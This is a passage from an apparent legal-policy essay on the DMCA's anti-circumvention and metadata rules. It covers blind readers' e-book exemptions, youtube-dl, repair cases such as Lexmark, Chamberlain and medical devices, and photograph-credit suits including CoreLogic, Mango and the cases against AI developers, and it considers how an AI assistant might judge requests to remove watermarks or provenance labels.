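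The next round ended in open disagreement. The AFB again brought a sample of five e-books and reported that four were inaccessible in the format it had tried. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2010), two of the five, a book on Einstein's theory and the works of Poe, were out of copyright, so nobody needed an exemption to unlock them. The AFB hadn't checked whether *Brian's Hunt* and *The Bridges of Madison County* existed in other formats, and Peters's staff found both on Bookshare, an online library for people with print disabilities. That left *The Sign of the Fish* by Joann Klusmeyer. Peters wrote that she fully supported access for blind readers but could not recommend an exemption based on "a single obscure book".

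The Librarian overruled her. He accepted her recommendation on every other class in that round, and he agreed that the decision had to rest on the evidence submitted. But he pointed out that the record included statements about books likely to be inaccessible, that nobody had opposed the exemption, and that it would bring broad benefits to society. He added that the Office had sent follow-up questions to the exemption's supporters in 2003 and 2006 but not this time, and that questions would have helped. He also called the process "at best ill-suited" to the larger problem of access for blind people.

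Peters was probably right about the evidence, but the rule made people prove too much. To show that a book qualified, a blind reader or a charity had to test every edition on every device to establish that no accessible edition existed anywhere. Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on access to knowledge, also recorded a complaint that many of the "accessible" editions didn't work on the equipment people had.

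The 2012 round dealt with both problems. The AFB and the American Council of the Blind estimated that about 1.8 million e-book titles were inaccessible. They also cited *The Mill River Recluse*, a Darcie Chan novel that all three major e-book stores sold. Only Apple's edition worked with assistive software, so a blind reader needed an Apple device to read it. NTIA, the Commerce Department's adviser, thought it unreasonable to make people spend hundreds of dollars on another device when the one they owned could serve the same purpose. Trade groups for publishers, film studios and record labels did not object to an exemption in principle but wanted to keep the condition that every edition be locked.

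They lost that argument. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2012) allowed a blind or otherwise print-disabled person to unlock a lawfully obtained e-book even if an accessible edition was on sale, as long as the rights owner received the ordinary price. Organisations that specialise in serving disabled readers could do so too. The exemption now specified who could use it and protected the publisher's income directly, so there was no need to search for other editions.

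In 2013, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization adopted the Marrakesh Treaty, which obliges countries to let people make accessible copies of books for readers with print disabilities and send those copies across borders. Article 7 requires countries to ensure that their laws against circumvention don't prevent those readers from benefiting from these rules. Congress amended copyright law in 2018 so that the United States could join, but it did not change section 1201. The US therefore relies on the three-year exemption to meet a permanent treaty obligation. In 2021 the Librarian matched the exemption's wording to the amended law and extended the exemption to sheet music.

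### The cost of asking again

For the first fifteen years, supporters who had won an exemption had to prove the harm again in the next round, even if nothing had changed and nobody objected. The American Foundation for the Blind filed a full legal comment in the 2015 round to keep what it had won in 2012. Regan Smith, then the Copyright Office's general counsel, told a Senate subcommittee that the foundation had gone through three rounds of comments and sent two affiliates to a hearing over that unopposed request. Charities and law-school clinics did much of this work.

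The Office changed its practice after a study it published in 2017. *Statement of Regan A. Smith* (Smith, 2020) describes the new procedure, in which a supporter files a short form with a signed declaration that the facts and the law haven't materially changed. Opponents may then submit evidence of a material change. If no meaningful opposition appears, the Office relies on the old record. In 2018 the AFB's exemption was approved on the basis of a four-paragraph statement.

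The Office made this large improvement without any change in the law, but the exemption still expires every three years. After the 2021 renewal, *Blind People Won the Right to Break Ebook DRM* (Price, 2021) repeated a WIRED article's description of advocates for the blind as fighting an endless battle for books that sighted people take for granted. The Copyright Office has recommended that Congress make an assistive-technology exemption permanent, but Congress hasn't done so. The Register now plans to renew the exemption, among others, until 2030.

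### Permission to unlock, without a lawful supplier

A blind reader with a valid exemption still has to open the lock, and very few readers know how. According to the extract of WIRED's article that Price published, blind readers depend on third-party programs. An exemption from the Librarian doesn't protect the people who write those programs. If Elcomsoft had resumed selling the Advanced eBook Processor in 2004 solely for blind customers, some of them could have used it lawfully, but Elcomsoft would still have risked a lawsuit for each copy it sold.

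Smith told the senators that the bans also create a difficulty for human helpers. They cover a "service" as well as a product, so a technically minded friend or a repair shop might break the law by unlocking a file for someone entitled to unlock it. Few cases have tested this, and the Office found substantial uncertainty about which kinds of help, if any, are legal. It recommended that Congress let the Librarian permit help given "at the direction of" the person the exemption is for. Congress had already passed such a rule for unlocking mobile phones.

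Copyright owners had a serious argument for keeping the bans. Several told the Office that the tool bans had kept circumvention products out of mainstream shops and so limited mass piracy. An unlocking program sold to blind readers works just as well for everyone else, and its seller can't easily check who is buying. Allowing circumvention but banning the tools lets Congress help a small group without creating a market that serves a much larger one, but it disadvantages people in the small group who can't program.

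The problem has two partial workarounds. The Office reads the ban on "manufacture" as aimed at people who supply others, so someone with an exemption may build a tool solely for personal use. Until recently, that helped only programmers. The exemption has also covered specialist organisations since 2012, so a library for the blind can unlock a book itself and give its members a readable copy without distributing an unlocking program. This works well for titles the library has chosen to convert, but less well for a new release or a course reader that one student needs within days.

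### youtube-dl

The same ban can affect tools with many lawful uses. On 23 October 2020, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a free program that saves copies of online videos, after a notice from the RIAA, the record labels' trade body, which had also written to Felten. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the RIAA alleged that the program's "clear purpose" included copying and distributing music without permission. It also alleged that the program got past YouTube's "rolling cipher" and that the code infringed copyright by referring to specific music videos in its automated tests.

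The Foundation objected that reporters, newsroom developers and archivists relied on youtube-dl. GitHub's *Standing up for developers* (2020) listed other legitimate purposes, including changing a video's playback speed for accessibility, preserving evidence of human-rights abuses, checking facts and saving videos that anyone may copy. None of these uses would have protected the program if it had been a circumvention tool. GitHub acknowledged that the law can require it to remove such a tool even if the code has many lawful uses.

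An argument about the lock rescued the program. EFF wrote to GitHub on the developers' behalf, explaining that YouTube sends every visitor's browser a short piece of code, which calculates a number and returns it to start the video. youtube-dl runs the same code. EFF argued that this isn't a protected lock, and that even if it were, the program uses it as intended and doesn't break it. Meanwhile, a maintainer removed the references to the music videos. GitHub restored the project on 16 November, a little over three weeks after taking it down.

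GitHub's decision doesn't bind a court. The record companies' lawsuit against Suno involves the same cipher, and if the companies win, youtube-dl could face legal trouble again.

The more lasting result was a new review procedure. GitHub promised that technical experts would check whether a project circumvents the lock described in the complaint, and lawyers whether the complaint stays within the law. If the answer is unclear, the code stays up. If the complaint seems valid, GitHub contacts the project's owner, twice if necessary, and offers a chance to make changes before removing anything. Even after a removal, the owner can usually recover the rest of the project's data. GitHub also promised $1 million for a fund to defend developers against unwarranted claims, and GitHub's *2020 Transparency Report* (2021) added that it would pay for independent legal advice.

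This was practical for GitHub partly because circumvention claims were rare, making up less than two per cent of the takedowns it processed. But it received 645 of them in 2025, up from 63 in 2020 and 41 per cent more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. youtube-dl is still on GitHub, although similar complaints brought down its separate website.

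The tenfold rise exaggerates the change. The first jump came in 2022, after GitHub added questions about circumvention to its complaint form and many more people ticked the box. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024) quotes GitHub as finding that removals for circumvention had not accelerated. GitHub's *Developer policy update* attributes the 2025 record to a few very large takedowns. So the figures show that copyright owners make this accusation more readily than they used to, but not how many useful tools have disappeared. They also leave out developers who never published a tool because they expected a notice.

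### One file or a reusable program

An assistant that edits one file for one person seems closer to performing the act than to supplying a tool for it, because the user gets an altered file but no means of altering another. The word "service" in the ban complicates this legally, at least for a feature advertised for unlocking e-books. Most provenance marks aren't locks, so the legal question seldom arises for them, but the distinction still helps in deciding how careful an assistant should be.

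Suppose a blind student uploads a scanned handout with a college logo printed across the text, and the logo confuses the software that turns the scan into speech. The assistant can return clean text. The student gets what a specialist library would have provided, but sooner, and nobody receives a tool that could remove a logo from a stolen photograph. Or suppose a reader with an intellectual disability asks for a plain-language version of a leaflet that an AI model wrote. A thorough rewrite may destroy the leaflet's text watermark, but refusing would leave the reader without a version they can understand. If it matters that AI wrote the original, the assistant can say so in the new version, and this reader is far more likely to notice a written statement than a statistical pattern.

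This kind of help carries a risk that Congress didn't have to consider in 1998. Congress could be lenient about some individual acts because most people lacked the skill to perform them, but an assistant supplies that skill to anyone who asks. If it removes the mark from any single file on request, for hundreds of millions of users, the overall effect is much the same as publishing a removal tool. The main difference is that an assistant, unlike a downloaded program, sees each file before changing it and can decline when the file is plainly a picture agency's unpaid preview, but this difference disappears if the assistant never declines.

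An assistant that writes a reusable program is making a tool, even if the user means to run it only at home. The Copyright Office's reading of the manufacturing ban matters more here, because a blind person who can't program can now ask an assistant to write a personal tool. That could close part of the gap the exemption leaves. But the assistant can't keep the program on one computer, and if the user posts it online, it will also work for people who have no disability and no exemption.

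GitHub distinguishes code that people could misuse from code that its author has set up for a particular misuse, which suggests a way to separate the easier requests from the harder ones. A script that turns lecture slides into readable text may lose the metadata, but its purpose is clear from what it does. A program that only removes a picture's watermark, and that its author wants to test on an agency's previews, resembles the version of youtube-dl that named music videos in its tests. In both cases, the assistant can judge the purpose from the design as well as from the user's account.

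The history of the e-book exemption is also a reason not to demand much proof from disabled users. For years, blind readers had to show that no accessible edition existed, and the best-known charity in the field almost lost the exemption over a sample of five books. An assistant that asked for evidence of a disability would impose a similar burden in every new conversation, and most users couldn't provide anything it could check. Suggesting an official accessible copy is often good advice and may save the user trouble. But refusing to help because such a copy exists would bring back the condition that the Librarian dropped in 2012, when the accessible edition of a novel opened only on an Apple device.

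## Repair: printer cartridges, garage doors, phones and tractors

Within a few years of the DMCA's passage, companies were also using section 1201 against businesses that sold cheap toner and spare garage remotes. Unlike the e-books that blind readers unlocked, these products are not the kind of work copyright exists to protect. But printers and garage door openers contain small computer programs, which copyright does protect, so a chip that checks whether a part comes from the original manufacturer can look like a lock on a copyrighted work in legal terms.

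### Lexmark's toner cartridges

Lexmark sold two kinds of cartridge for its laser printers. Anyone could refill the full-price kind. Buyers of the discounted kind agreed, through terms on the box, to use the cartridge once and return it to Lexmark. A chip on the cartridge enforced the deal. The chip and the printer each calculated a code, and if the codes didn't match, the printer wouldn't print. Static Control Components made a substitute chip that passed this check and sold it to firms that refilled the discounted cartridges.

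Lexmark sued in December 2002. The Sixth Circuit's *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2004) describes the two programs on which its case depended. One ran the printer's motor and paper feed. The other, stored on the cartridge, estimated how much toner was left and took up less memory than the name of the lawsuit would. Lexmark argued that the check controlled access to both programs, so the substitute chip violated the tool ban. It also sued for ordinary copyright infringement, because Static Control had copied the toner program exactly. In 2003 a trial judge in Kentucky agreed with Lexmark and ordered Static Control to stop selling the chip. He reasoned that "access" includes the ability to use a program, and the check prevented use.

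The appeals court overturned that order in October 2004. Anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could read the motor program from its memory, so the check blocked printing but not access to the program. (This is the decision about the unlocked front door that the judge in the Suno case quoted.) The toner program probably had no copyright, because the printer wouldn't work without those exact bytes, which made them a sort of password. The court added that Congress had shown no interest in punishing people for getting past a measure that only stops them from using goods they have bought.

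Manufacturers could easily get round this reasoning. Lexmark, for example, could encrypt the motor program and write a longer, more creative toner program. Judge Merritt, who agreed with the result, wrote separately to warn about this. He suggested that carmakers could use lock-out chips to control the whole market in replacement parts. He wanted to require plaintiffs to prove that the defendant meant to pirate a copyrighted work. He also pointed out that a large company can deter a smaller rival with the cost of a long lawsuit, whoever is right. His colleagues didn't adopt his rule. In *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering*, a report for Congress, Jeweler (2004) thought it unclear how far the decision encouraged manufacturers to lock up their code more thoroughly.

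### Chamberlain's garage doors

Another appeals court had already gone further that August. Chamberlain made garage door openers with a "rolling code", which kept changing the radio signal so that a thief couldn't record it and play it back. Skylink sold a universal remote, the Model 39, that didn't use the rolling code but could still open Chamberlain's doors. Chamberlain sued under the tool ban, arguing that the remote bypassed a lock on the openers' software. Chamberlain didn't claim that Skylink or any homeowner had infringed its copyright.

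Chamberlain did have a security argument. After it lost at trial, a company representative told a trade magazine that the ruling would make rolling-code remotes less secure (Wadsworth, 2003, *Chamberlain Appeals Landmark Technology Ruling*). The security concern may have been a good reason not to buy a Model 39, but it had nothing to do with copying software.

The trial judge had ruled for Skylink because Chamberlain never told customers which remotes they could use, and because homeowners had to program the new remote into the opener themselves. On that reasoning, Chamberlain might have won if it had added a few lines of small print. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mostly hears patent disputes, gave broader reasons in an opinion reprinted in Duke Law's *Anti-Circumvention*. If Chamberlain was right, the judges wrote, a burglar who disabled the alarm in a house full of books would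 violate copyright law. They added that any manufacturer could put one copyrighted sentence in a product, protect it with trivial encryption and then stop customers from using a competitor's parts.

The court held that section 1201 prohibits only access that bears "a reasonable relationship to the protections that the Copyright Act otherwise affords". A company suing over a tool therefore had to show that the tool let outsiders reach a copyrighted work without authority, in a way that infringed copyright or made infringement easier. It also had to show that the tool met one of the three criteria in the section's ban on tools. Chamberlain couldn't show that a spare remote threatened any right under copyright law.

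### The Ninth Circuit rejects the test

Six years after *Chamberlain*, the Ninth Circuit, a court with more influence over the software industry, refused to follow its test in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). Blizzard, which runs the online game *World of Warcraft*, used a program called Warden to detect players who used software to control their characters. MDY sold such software, called Glider, and adjusted it to avoid Warden. The court found that Glider's users had broken Blizzard's terms of use but had not infringed its copyright, since they neither copied nor altered the game. Under *Chamberlain*, the lack of infringement would have ended the section 1201 claim, but MDY still lost part of it because Warden controlled access to the live experience of playing.

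The court relied mostly on the statute's text. The ban on tools for defeating copy controls mentions "a right of a copyright owner", but the ban on defeating access controls doesn't. Congress also listed unscrambling a work as an example of circumvention, though someone who unscrambles a film and watches it hasn't necessarily infringed anything. And if the access-control ban covered only infringers, Congress would have had no reason to let the Librarian exempt people with noninfringing uses.

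This reading of the statute is hard to dispute, but it brings back the worry about spare parts. The judges replied that Congress could amend the law and the Librarian of Congress could grant exemptions. They left open what would happen if a company used section 1201 to shut out a direct competitor, since Blizzard wasn't trying to do that.

Neither appeals court binds the other, so a repairer's legal position can depend on where the case is heard. Nobody knows how many repairers give up before reaching court. Asay (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the DMCA's Anti-Circumvention Provisions*, warns that most of what people believe about section 1201 comes from anecdotes.

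### Exemptions for phones, vehicles and other devices

The Librarian's exemptions have a mixed record as a remedy. In 2006 the Librarian first allowed people to unlock mobile phones for use on another company's network. In 2012 the Librarian decided that enough unlocked phones were on sale and ended the exemption for new phones. From late January 2013, customers who unlocked a new phone without the network's permission risked violating federal copyright law.

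More than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and in 2014 Congress reversed the decision with support from both parties. It restored the old phone-unlocking exemption, which still comes up for renewal, and permanently allowed owners to have someone else do the unlocking. Duke Law describes the result as permanent permission to unlock phones, which is not strictly accurate.

In 2015, the Librarian also let owners of cars, trucks and tractors bypass software locks for diagnosis, repair and lawful modification. Deere, the tractor maker, had argued that buyers received only an implied licence to run the software in their machines. The Environmental Protection Agency also objected, fearing that owners would disable emissions controls. The Librarian delayed the exemption for a year and withheld it from anyone who broke environmental or safety rules. A month before the decision,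 the agency had accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Owners do tamper with emissions controls, so the agency's fear had some basis, but Volkswagen had already done so on a much larger scale.

In 2018 the Librarian extended the repair exemption to phones, home appliances and home systems such as heating, and in 2021 to most other consumer devices, boats and medical equipment. The exemption for game consoles is much narrower, because the makers' warnings about pirated games were more plausible for consoles. It allows people to replace a broken disc drive if they restore the lock afterwards.

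For the 2024 round, the consumer group Public Knowledge and iFixit, a company that sells parts and publishes repair guides, asked for an exemption covering all commercial and industrial equipment. Their best-known example was McDonald's soft-serve ice cream machines. The Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supported the request. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Register's Recommendation* assessed it by type of machine.

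| Equipment | Supporters' case | Register's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant and shop food equipment | Locks hid the error codes on soft-serve machines, ovens and refrigerators | Accepted |
| Industrial food equipment | Part of the broad request, with little evidence of its own | Refused, because these machines may differ from those in restaurants |
| Construction equipment | Owners needed the manufacturers' diagnostic kits to read some fault codes | Refused, because the software they wanted seemed to be in the kits, and the Librarian can't authorise the supply of tools |
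| Factory controllers | Owners lost access when an administrator left or a supplier closed | Refused, because users often set the passwords themselves and could recover some of them |
| Business servers, storage and mainframes | Manufacturers kept the necessary keys, and some older mainframes became impossible to repair | Refused, because few examples showed the ban stopping a repair, and maintenance contracts were common |

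The Register may have judged each of these records correctly. But repairers had to document harm separately for each kind of machine, and nobody had to show that fixing a mainframe leads to copyright infringement. The question of piracy came up only later in the analysis, and it was easy to answer for food equipment, because the software is made for one model of machine and has no separate market. Repairing an oven gives people more reason to use its software. Opponents had a better argument about business computers, whose makers sometimes price the software separately.

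### Safety arguments and the medical-device case

Manufacturers have cited safety at least as much as piracy. In 2024 a trade association for equipment dealers warned that faulty repairs to construction machinery could cause accidents and environmental damage, and technology companies said that breaking the locks on business computers could help hackers. A representative of iFixit and the Canadian Repair Coalition replied that other laws deal with cybersecurity better and that criminals are unlikely to worry about section 1201.

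The argument is most serious for medical equipment. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, has described independent repair companies as unregulated businesses "hacking into life-saving medical devices". NEMA (2024), the parent association for imaging manufacturers, also complained that these companies exploit copyrighted software for profit. In the 2021 round, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates the devices, did not accept that an exemption would necessarily make them less safe.

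The manufacturers sued over the exemption anyway. A trial court dismissed the case, but in June 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that courts could review the Librarian's exemptions. The trial court then upheld the exemption in July 2025, finding the Librarian's explanation "thorough and well-reasoned", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Hacking Exemption for Medical Device Repair Upheld Again* (2025). On appeal, the manufacturers argued that the Librarian had in effect exempted blatant infringement. Bloomberg Government's *Med Tech Groups' Device Exemption Challenge Meets Wary Court* (2026) described the judges as sceptical during a nearly two-hour hearing.

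On 1 September 2026 the appeals court ruled against the manufacturers. It held that the Librarian had reasonably concluded that opening this software to diagnose, maintain or repair a device is likely to be fair use, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For DMCA* (2026). The manufacturers had argued that the exemption let outside firms use software whose main purpose was repair, as Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026) records. That is a copyright argument, but the argument about patients is not, since a judge deciding whether a repair is fair use has no particular reason to consider whether the technician can calibrate a scanner.

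Despite the win in court, the exemption's supporters must make their case again, and the U.S. Copyright Office will accept written arguments until 22 March 2027. No other exemption in the current round requires this, including the one for food equipment, which Public Knowledge and iFixit petitioned to renew.

### Permanent rules for repair

Canada has avoided this cycle through two amendments to its Copyright Act, which became law in November 2024 and don't expire. One lets people circumvent a lock to diagnose, maintain or repair a product, and the other lets them do so to make a product work with other products. Repair advocates still complained that the amendments did too little for people who supply the tools.

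A 2024 European Union directive instead bars makers of certain products, including washing machines and phones, from using software or hardware techniques that obstruct repair unless they have a legitimate reason, which can include protecting intellectual property. Member states had to apply the directive from July 2026.

Some American repair efforts also work outside section 1201. The REPAIR Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in 2025, would require vehicle makers to share repair data and tools with owners and independent garages. In January 2025 the FTC sued Deere under competition law, alleging that only authorised dealers could get its full repair software. Farmers had already had a section 1201 exemption for their tractors for years, but an exemption doesn't require the manufacturer to provide anything.

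### Repairing marked files

Companies could invoke Section 1201 in disputes over toner and garage remotes because its ban applies whenever someone gets past a lock, even if no copying follows. A policy of refusing every request to remove a provenance mark could be too broad in the same way. An assistant can instead ask a version of the *Chamberlain* question, which is whether removing the mark would help cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

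A newspaper archive may have a photograph whose Content Credentials no longer pass verification because an old program re-saved the file and damaged the record. The archivist wants to delete the broken record and attach a new one. If an assistant refused ever to delete credentials, readers would still see a tampering warning on a genuine picture. The assistant would do better to help, provided the new record says what happened to the file and doesn't present the repaired copy as the camera's original. If the assistant can't sign such a record, it can leave that step to the archive.

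Format conversion is more common and usually less delicate. A museum may need thousands of scans in a format its website can display, and the conversion may drop the photographers' names and the licence terms. The assistant can write a script that copies this information across, and can tell the museum if the new format has no place for some of it. The condition for game consoles is similar, since the owner may make the repair but must put the lock back. Refusing to convert the scans would protect nobody, and the museum would probably use an ordinary converter that drops the names without warning.

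Restoring a damaged photograph takes more judgement. Someone might scan a grandparent's wedding portrait and ask an assistant to repair a tear that runs through the studio's name in the corner. The assistant can rebuild the lettering if enough of it survives, or leave the corner alone. Even if the name disappears, a family that wants the portrait on its wall is unlikely to harm the studio. But someone who asks an assistant to "restore" a recent school photograph by removing the word PROOF printed across it is asking for the clean copy that the photographer sells.

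The repair cases give weaker support for removing marks that disclose AI use. When a printer's owner fits a refilled cartridge, Lexmark loses a sale but can compete for the next one. The owner of a generated picture who removes its label may deceive thousands of strangers, who have no such remedy. Owning the file is therefore a weaker reason to help than owning the printer, and an assistant still has to consider who will see the picture without its label.

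## Photographs stripped of their metadata: a law that asks about intent

Section 1202 of the DMCA, which protects copyright management information, is the existing US law closest to a rule against removing watermarks. The toner and garage-door companies could sue under section 1201 without claiming that anyone had copied their work. A photographer whose name was removed from a file has a harder task under section 1202, which requires connecting the removal to copyright infringement and showing what the remover knew about that connection.

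### What the section protects

The list of protected information in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 1202* includes titles, authors, owners, terms of use, the names of credited performers, writers and directors, and numbers, symbols or links that lead to any of this information. Location isn't on the list, so a parent who deletes it from a family photograph generally isn't removing protected information. The definition also excludes personal information about the user of a copy, which probably leaves out the codes that let film studios trace a leaked copy to its recipient.

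The section prohibits removing or altering this information, distributing altered information, and distributing the work after the information has been removed. None of this is a violation if the copyright owner or the law authorises it, so photographers can delete their own names or let a client do so.

A plaintiff must then prove two things about the defendant's state of mind. Courts call this "double scienter", from the legal term for guilty knowledge. First, a remover must have acted intentionally, and a distributor must actually know that someone removed or changed the information without permission. Second, the defendant must know, or in a civil suit have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. The smallest statutory award, $2,500 for each violation, equals the largest for breaking a digital lock. Section 1202 has no equivalent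 of the tool ban.

The link to infringement was a late addition. The Ninth Circuit's *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018) recounts that the first draft of the treaty behind the DMCA, from August 1996, would have prohibited any knowing removal of ownership marks without authority. Delegates asked for a connection to an infringing purpose, and the narrower final text, adopted that December, included one. In 1997 Marybeth Peters, the Register of Copyrights, assured Congress that the DMCA section would not apply to people who acted innocently.

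### *Stevens v. CoreLogic*

In the main case on the second mental test, Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photographed houses for estate agents, who uploaded the pictures to property databases that ran on CoreLogic's software. The photographers kept the copyright. To make pages load faster, the software saved a smaller copy of each picture and deleted the original. CoreLogic built this feature partly from ready-made code that couldn't read or write camera metadata, so the copies lost any name or copyright notice stored there. Plenty of other software also lost metadata. In tests in 2015, seven of fifteen social media sites, including Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, failed to preserve it.

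The photographers sued in May 2014. Within a few months, CoreLogic changed the software to preserve camera metadata, but the photographers said it still dropped the metadata that news organisations use for captions and credits.

The photographers mainly argued that without the metadata, someone might use their pictures undetected. The Ninth Circuit replied that this possibility exists whenever anyone removes such information, so accepting it as proof would make the second mental test pointless. The photographers needed evidence that infringement was likely to follow, such as a pattern of conduct that CoreLogic knew or should have known about, though they didn't have to wait for an actual infringement or prove that one was certain.

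The photographers' own testimony weakened their case. Vandel had never looked at the metadata of a picture in one of these databases. Both times he learned that someone was using his pictures without permission, an estate agent had told him. Stevens hadn't known that people could read metadata from a picture on the internet. The court also pointed out that a thief who wants to avoid detection can delete the metadata without CoreLogic's help.

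Above the Law (2018) found the result somewhat surprising, since the judge who wrote the opinion had written a couple of years earlier that direct proof of wrongful intent is rarely available. The two opinions can be reconciled, because the court would accept indirect evidence and the photographers had offered almost none. But the decision is hard on owners whose pictures are stolen, because a missing name makes the theft harder to find and therefore to prove. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2019.

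The appeals court didn't decide whether CoreLogic had removed anything "intentionally", whether the photographers had implicitly agreed to the removal, or whether a software developer can be liable for what others do with its product.

### *Mango v. BuzzFeed*

BuzzFeed lost a case over a photograph. In January 2017 the *New York Post* published Gregory Mango's picture of Raymond Parker, the central figure in a discrimination suit against New York City, with Mango's name printed below it. Almost three months later a BuzzFeed journalist, Michael Hayes, downloaded the picture from the *Post*'s website, used it without asking Mango, and credited it to the law firm that represented Parker.

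BuzzFeed admitted infringing the copyright but denied violating section 1202. It relied on *CoreLogic* to argue that it had no reason to expect anyone else to infringe later. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Mango v. BuzzFeed, Inc.* (2020) because the statute refers to "an infringement" without specifying whose. A defendant who hides their own infringement behind a false credit satisfies the test. The judges saw no conflict with *CoreLogic*, since Stevens and Vandel had never alleged that CoreLogic infringed their copyright.

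The evidence about Hayes was also much stronger than anything the property photographers had. He had written more than 1,000 articles for BuzzFeed, all with pictures, and usually credited the photographer or photo agency. He testified that he knew he needed permission. He said one of Parker's lawyers had advised him to use the picture, but the lawyer couldn't recall saying so and found it hard to imagine. The trial judge didn't believe Hayes. Mango received $5,000 for the removal of his credit and $3,750 for the copying itself, and BuzzFeed had to pay nearly $67,000 towards his legal costs.

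### Whether a visible watermark counts

A watermark that names the photographer or agency is probably copyright management information (CMI), though these courts didn't have to decide whether visible watermarks qualify. The Ninth Circuit called watermarks a form of "visible CMI", but its ruling didn't depend on that because CoreLogic's software didn't remove them. In Mango's case, the Second Circuit protected a printed credit and added that the photographer didn't need to have attached it personally. In 2011, another appeals court sided with a photographer whose name a radio company had cropped out before posting a picture online. It would be odd for a name to be protected in the margin but not on the picture itself.

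An invisible watermark could qualify too, if it carries the owner's name or a number that can be used to find it. A signal that shows only that an AI tool made the picture is much less likely to qualify, because it doesn't identify an author, owner or terms of use.

The *CoreLogic* opinion also cites a legal handbook that advises photographers to put their details on the face of the image, on the grounds that painting over a watermark is more likely to look deliberate than losing metadata. People seldom paint out a name by accident, so a request to remove a watermark gives an assistant some evidence of intent.

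### Suits against AI developers

Programmers, publishers and artists have sued AI companies under section 1202. Some say a developer removed their names while preparing training data, and others say a model reproduces their work without their names.

The programmers who sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI relied mainly on the second theory. They had published code under licences that require every copy to carry the author's name and copyright notice, and they alleged that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, could reproduce the code without either. The trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the section 1202 claims in 2024. He ruled that the section covers only identical copies and that the programmers hadn't plausibly alleged any, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024).

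This "identicality" rule became the main question on appeal. Mealey's' *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case* (2025) reports the programmers' argument that the statute contains no such requirement and that the exact copies used in training would satisfy it anyway. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group for app makers, argued that the rule didn't fit Congress's aim of writing a law that could adapt to new technology. EFF defended the rule, arguing that removing a name from an existing work is different from creating a new work without one.

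In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue, but that they had no claim. The court reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the information, rather than taking information off an existing copy. The examples that the complaint called "essentially verbatim" didn't change the outcome. On this reasoning, whether anyone removed something from a copy that had it matters more than how closely the output resembles the original. The court didn't consider the programmers' argument about training data because they had forfeited it. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* as a refusal to stretch a narrow provision.

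The court's reading fits the word "remove". It is less satisfying for a programmer whose code reappears almost word for word without their name, but that programmer could still sue for ordinary copyright infringement.

The training-data theory has done better in New York. In February 2024 the news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet accused OpenAI of removing authors' names, titles and other details from thousands of articles before using them to train ChatGPT. A judge dismissed the case that November because the publishers hadn't shown a concrete injury. The Second Circuit revived it by two votes to one on 4 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). According to Raw Story's own report (2026), the judges linked the alleged removal to unauthorised copying of the articles, which courts have long recognised as an injury. The publishers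 may now amend their complaint, but the court hasn't decided whether OpenAI violated section 1202.

The news site The Intercept filed a similar suit in the same month as Raw Story. In November 2024 another Manhattan judge, Jed Rakoff, let its removal claim against OpenAI go ahead but dismissed its claims against Microsoft. The case later joined a group of copyright suits against OpenAI that one New York court is handling together. The parties are still arguing over whether training is fair use, and Law360's *More Amicus Briefs Flood NYT, OpenAI Copyright Case* reported that outside groups have filed briefs on both sides. The fair use question also matters for section 1202, because if the copying was lawful, there may be no infringement for the missing names to conceal.

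A federal judge in California dismissed a 3D artist's suit alleging that Meta removed information from training images, but allowed the artist to try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. None of these four suits has yet established that an AI developer violated the section.

### Intent as a test for an assistant

A refusal policy modelled on section 1202 would spare most of the people whom a flat ban would hurt. An assistant could shrink a photograph, delete its location, repair a torn wedding portrait, or remove a logo for the company that owns both the logo and the picture. *CoreLogic* is also a good answer to the argument that an assistant should refuse because any unmarked file might be misused. Stevens and Vandel made roughly that argument in the case.

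The same policy would miss much of the harm that AI labels are meant to prevent. Suppose a user generates a picture of a flood in a real town and wants the AI label removed before posting it as news. The picture may have no copyright owner and the label names no author, so there is no copyright to infringe and probably no protected information to remove. Photographs by US government employees also have no US copyright, so someone could delete the Content Credentials from a NASA photograph and then call it a fake without violating section 1202.

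A developer could keep the law's test but replace "infringement" with "deception". An assistant would then decline when it had reason to know that removing a label would help mislead people. This works for the flood picture if the user says where it will appear. But the same unlabelled picture is harmless in a film storyboard, and a user making a storyboard may never mention it. Courts have also spent a long time defining copyright infringement, and a model would have much less to guide it in deciding what counts as deception.

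Either version depends on knowing what the user has in mind, and the two court cases show how hard that can be to establish. The property photographers questioned 16 CoreLogic employees under oath, received answers to 42 written questions and made 114 requests for documents, and they still couldn't prove their point. Mango's judge had a full day of trial and could watch Hayes explain himself. An assistant may have only one picture and the words "clean this up, please". It would turn away nearly everyone if it demanded proof of innocence. If it declined only on proof of bad intent, it would stop only the users who stated that intent, and others would soon learn not to mention it.

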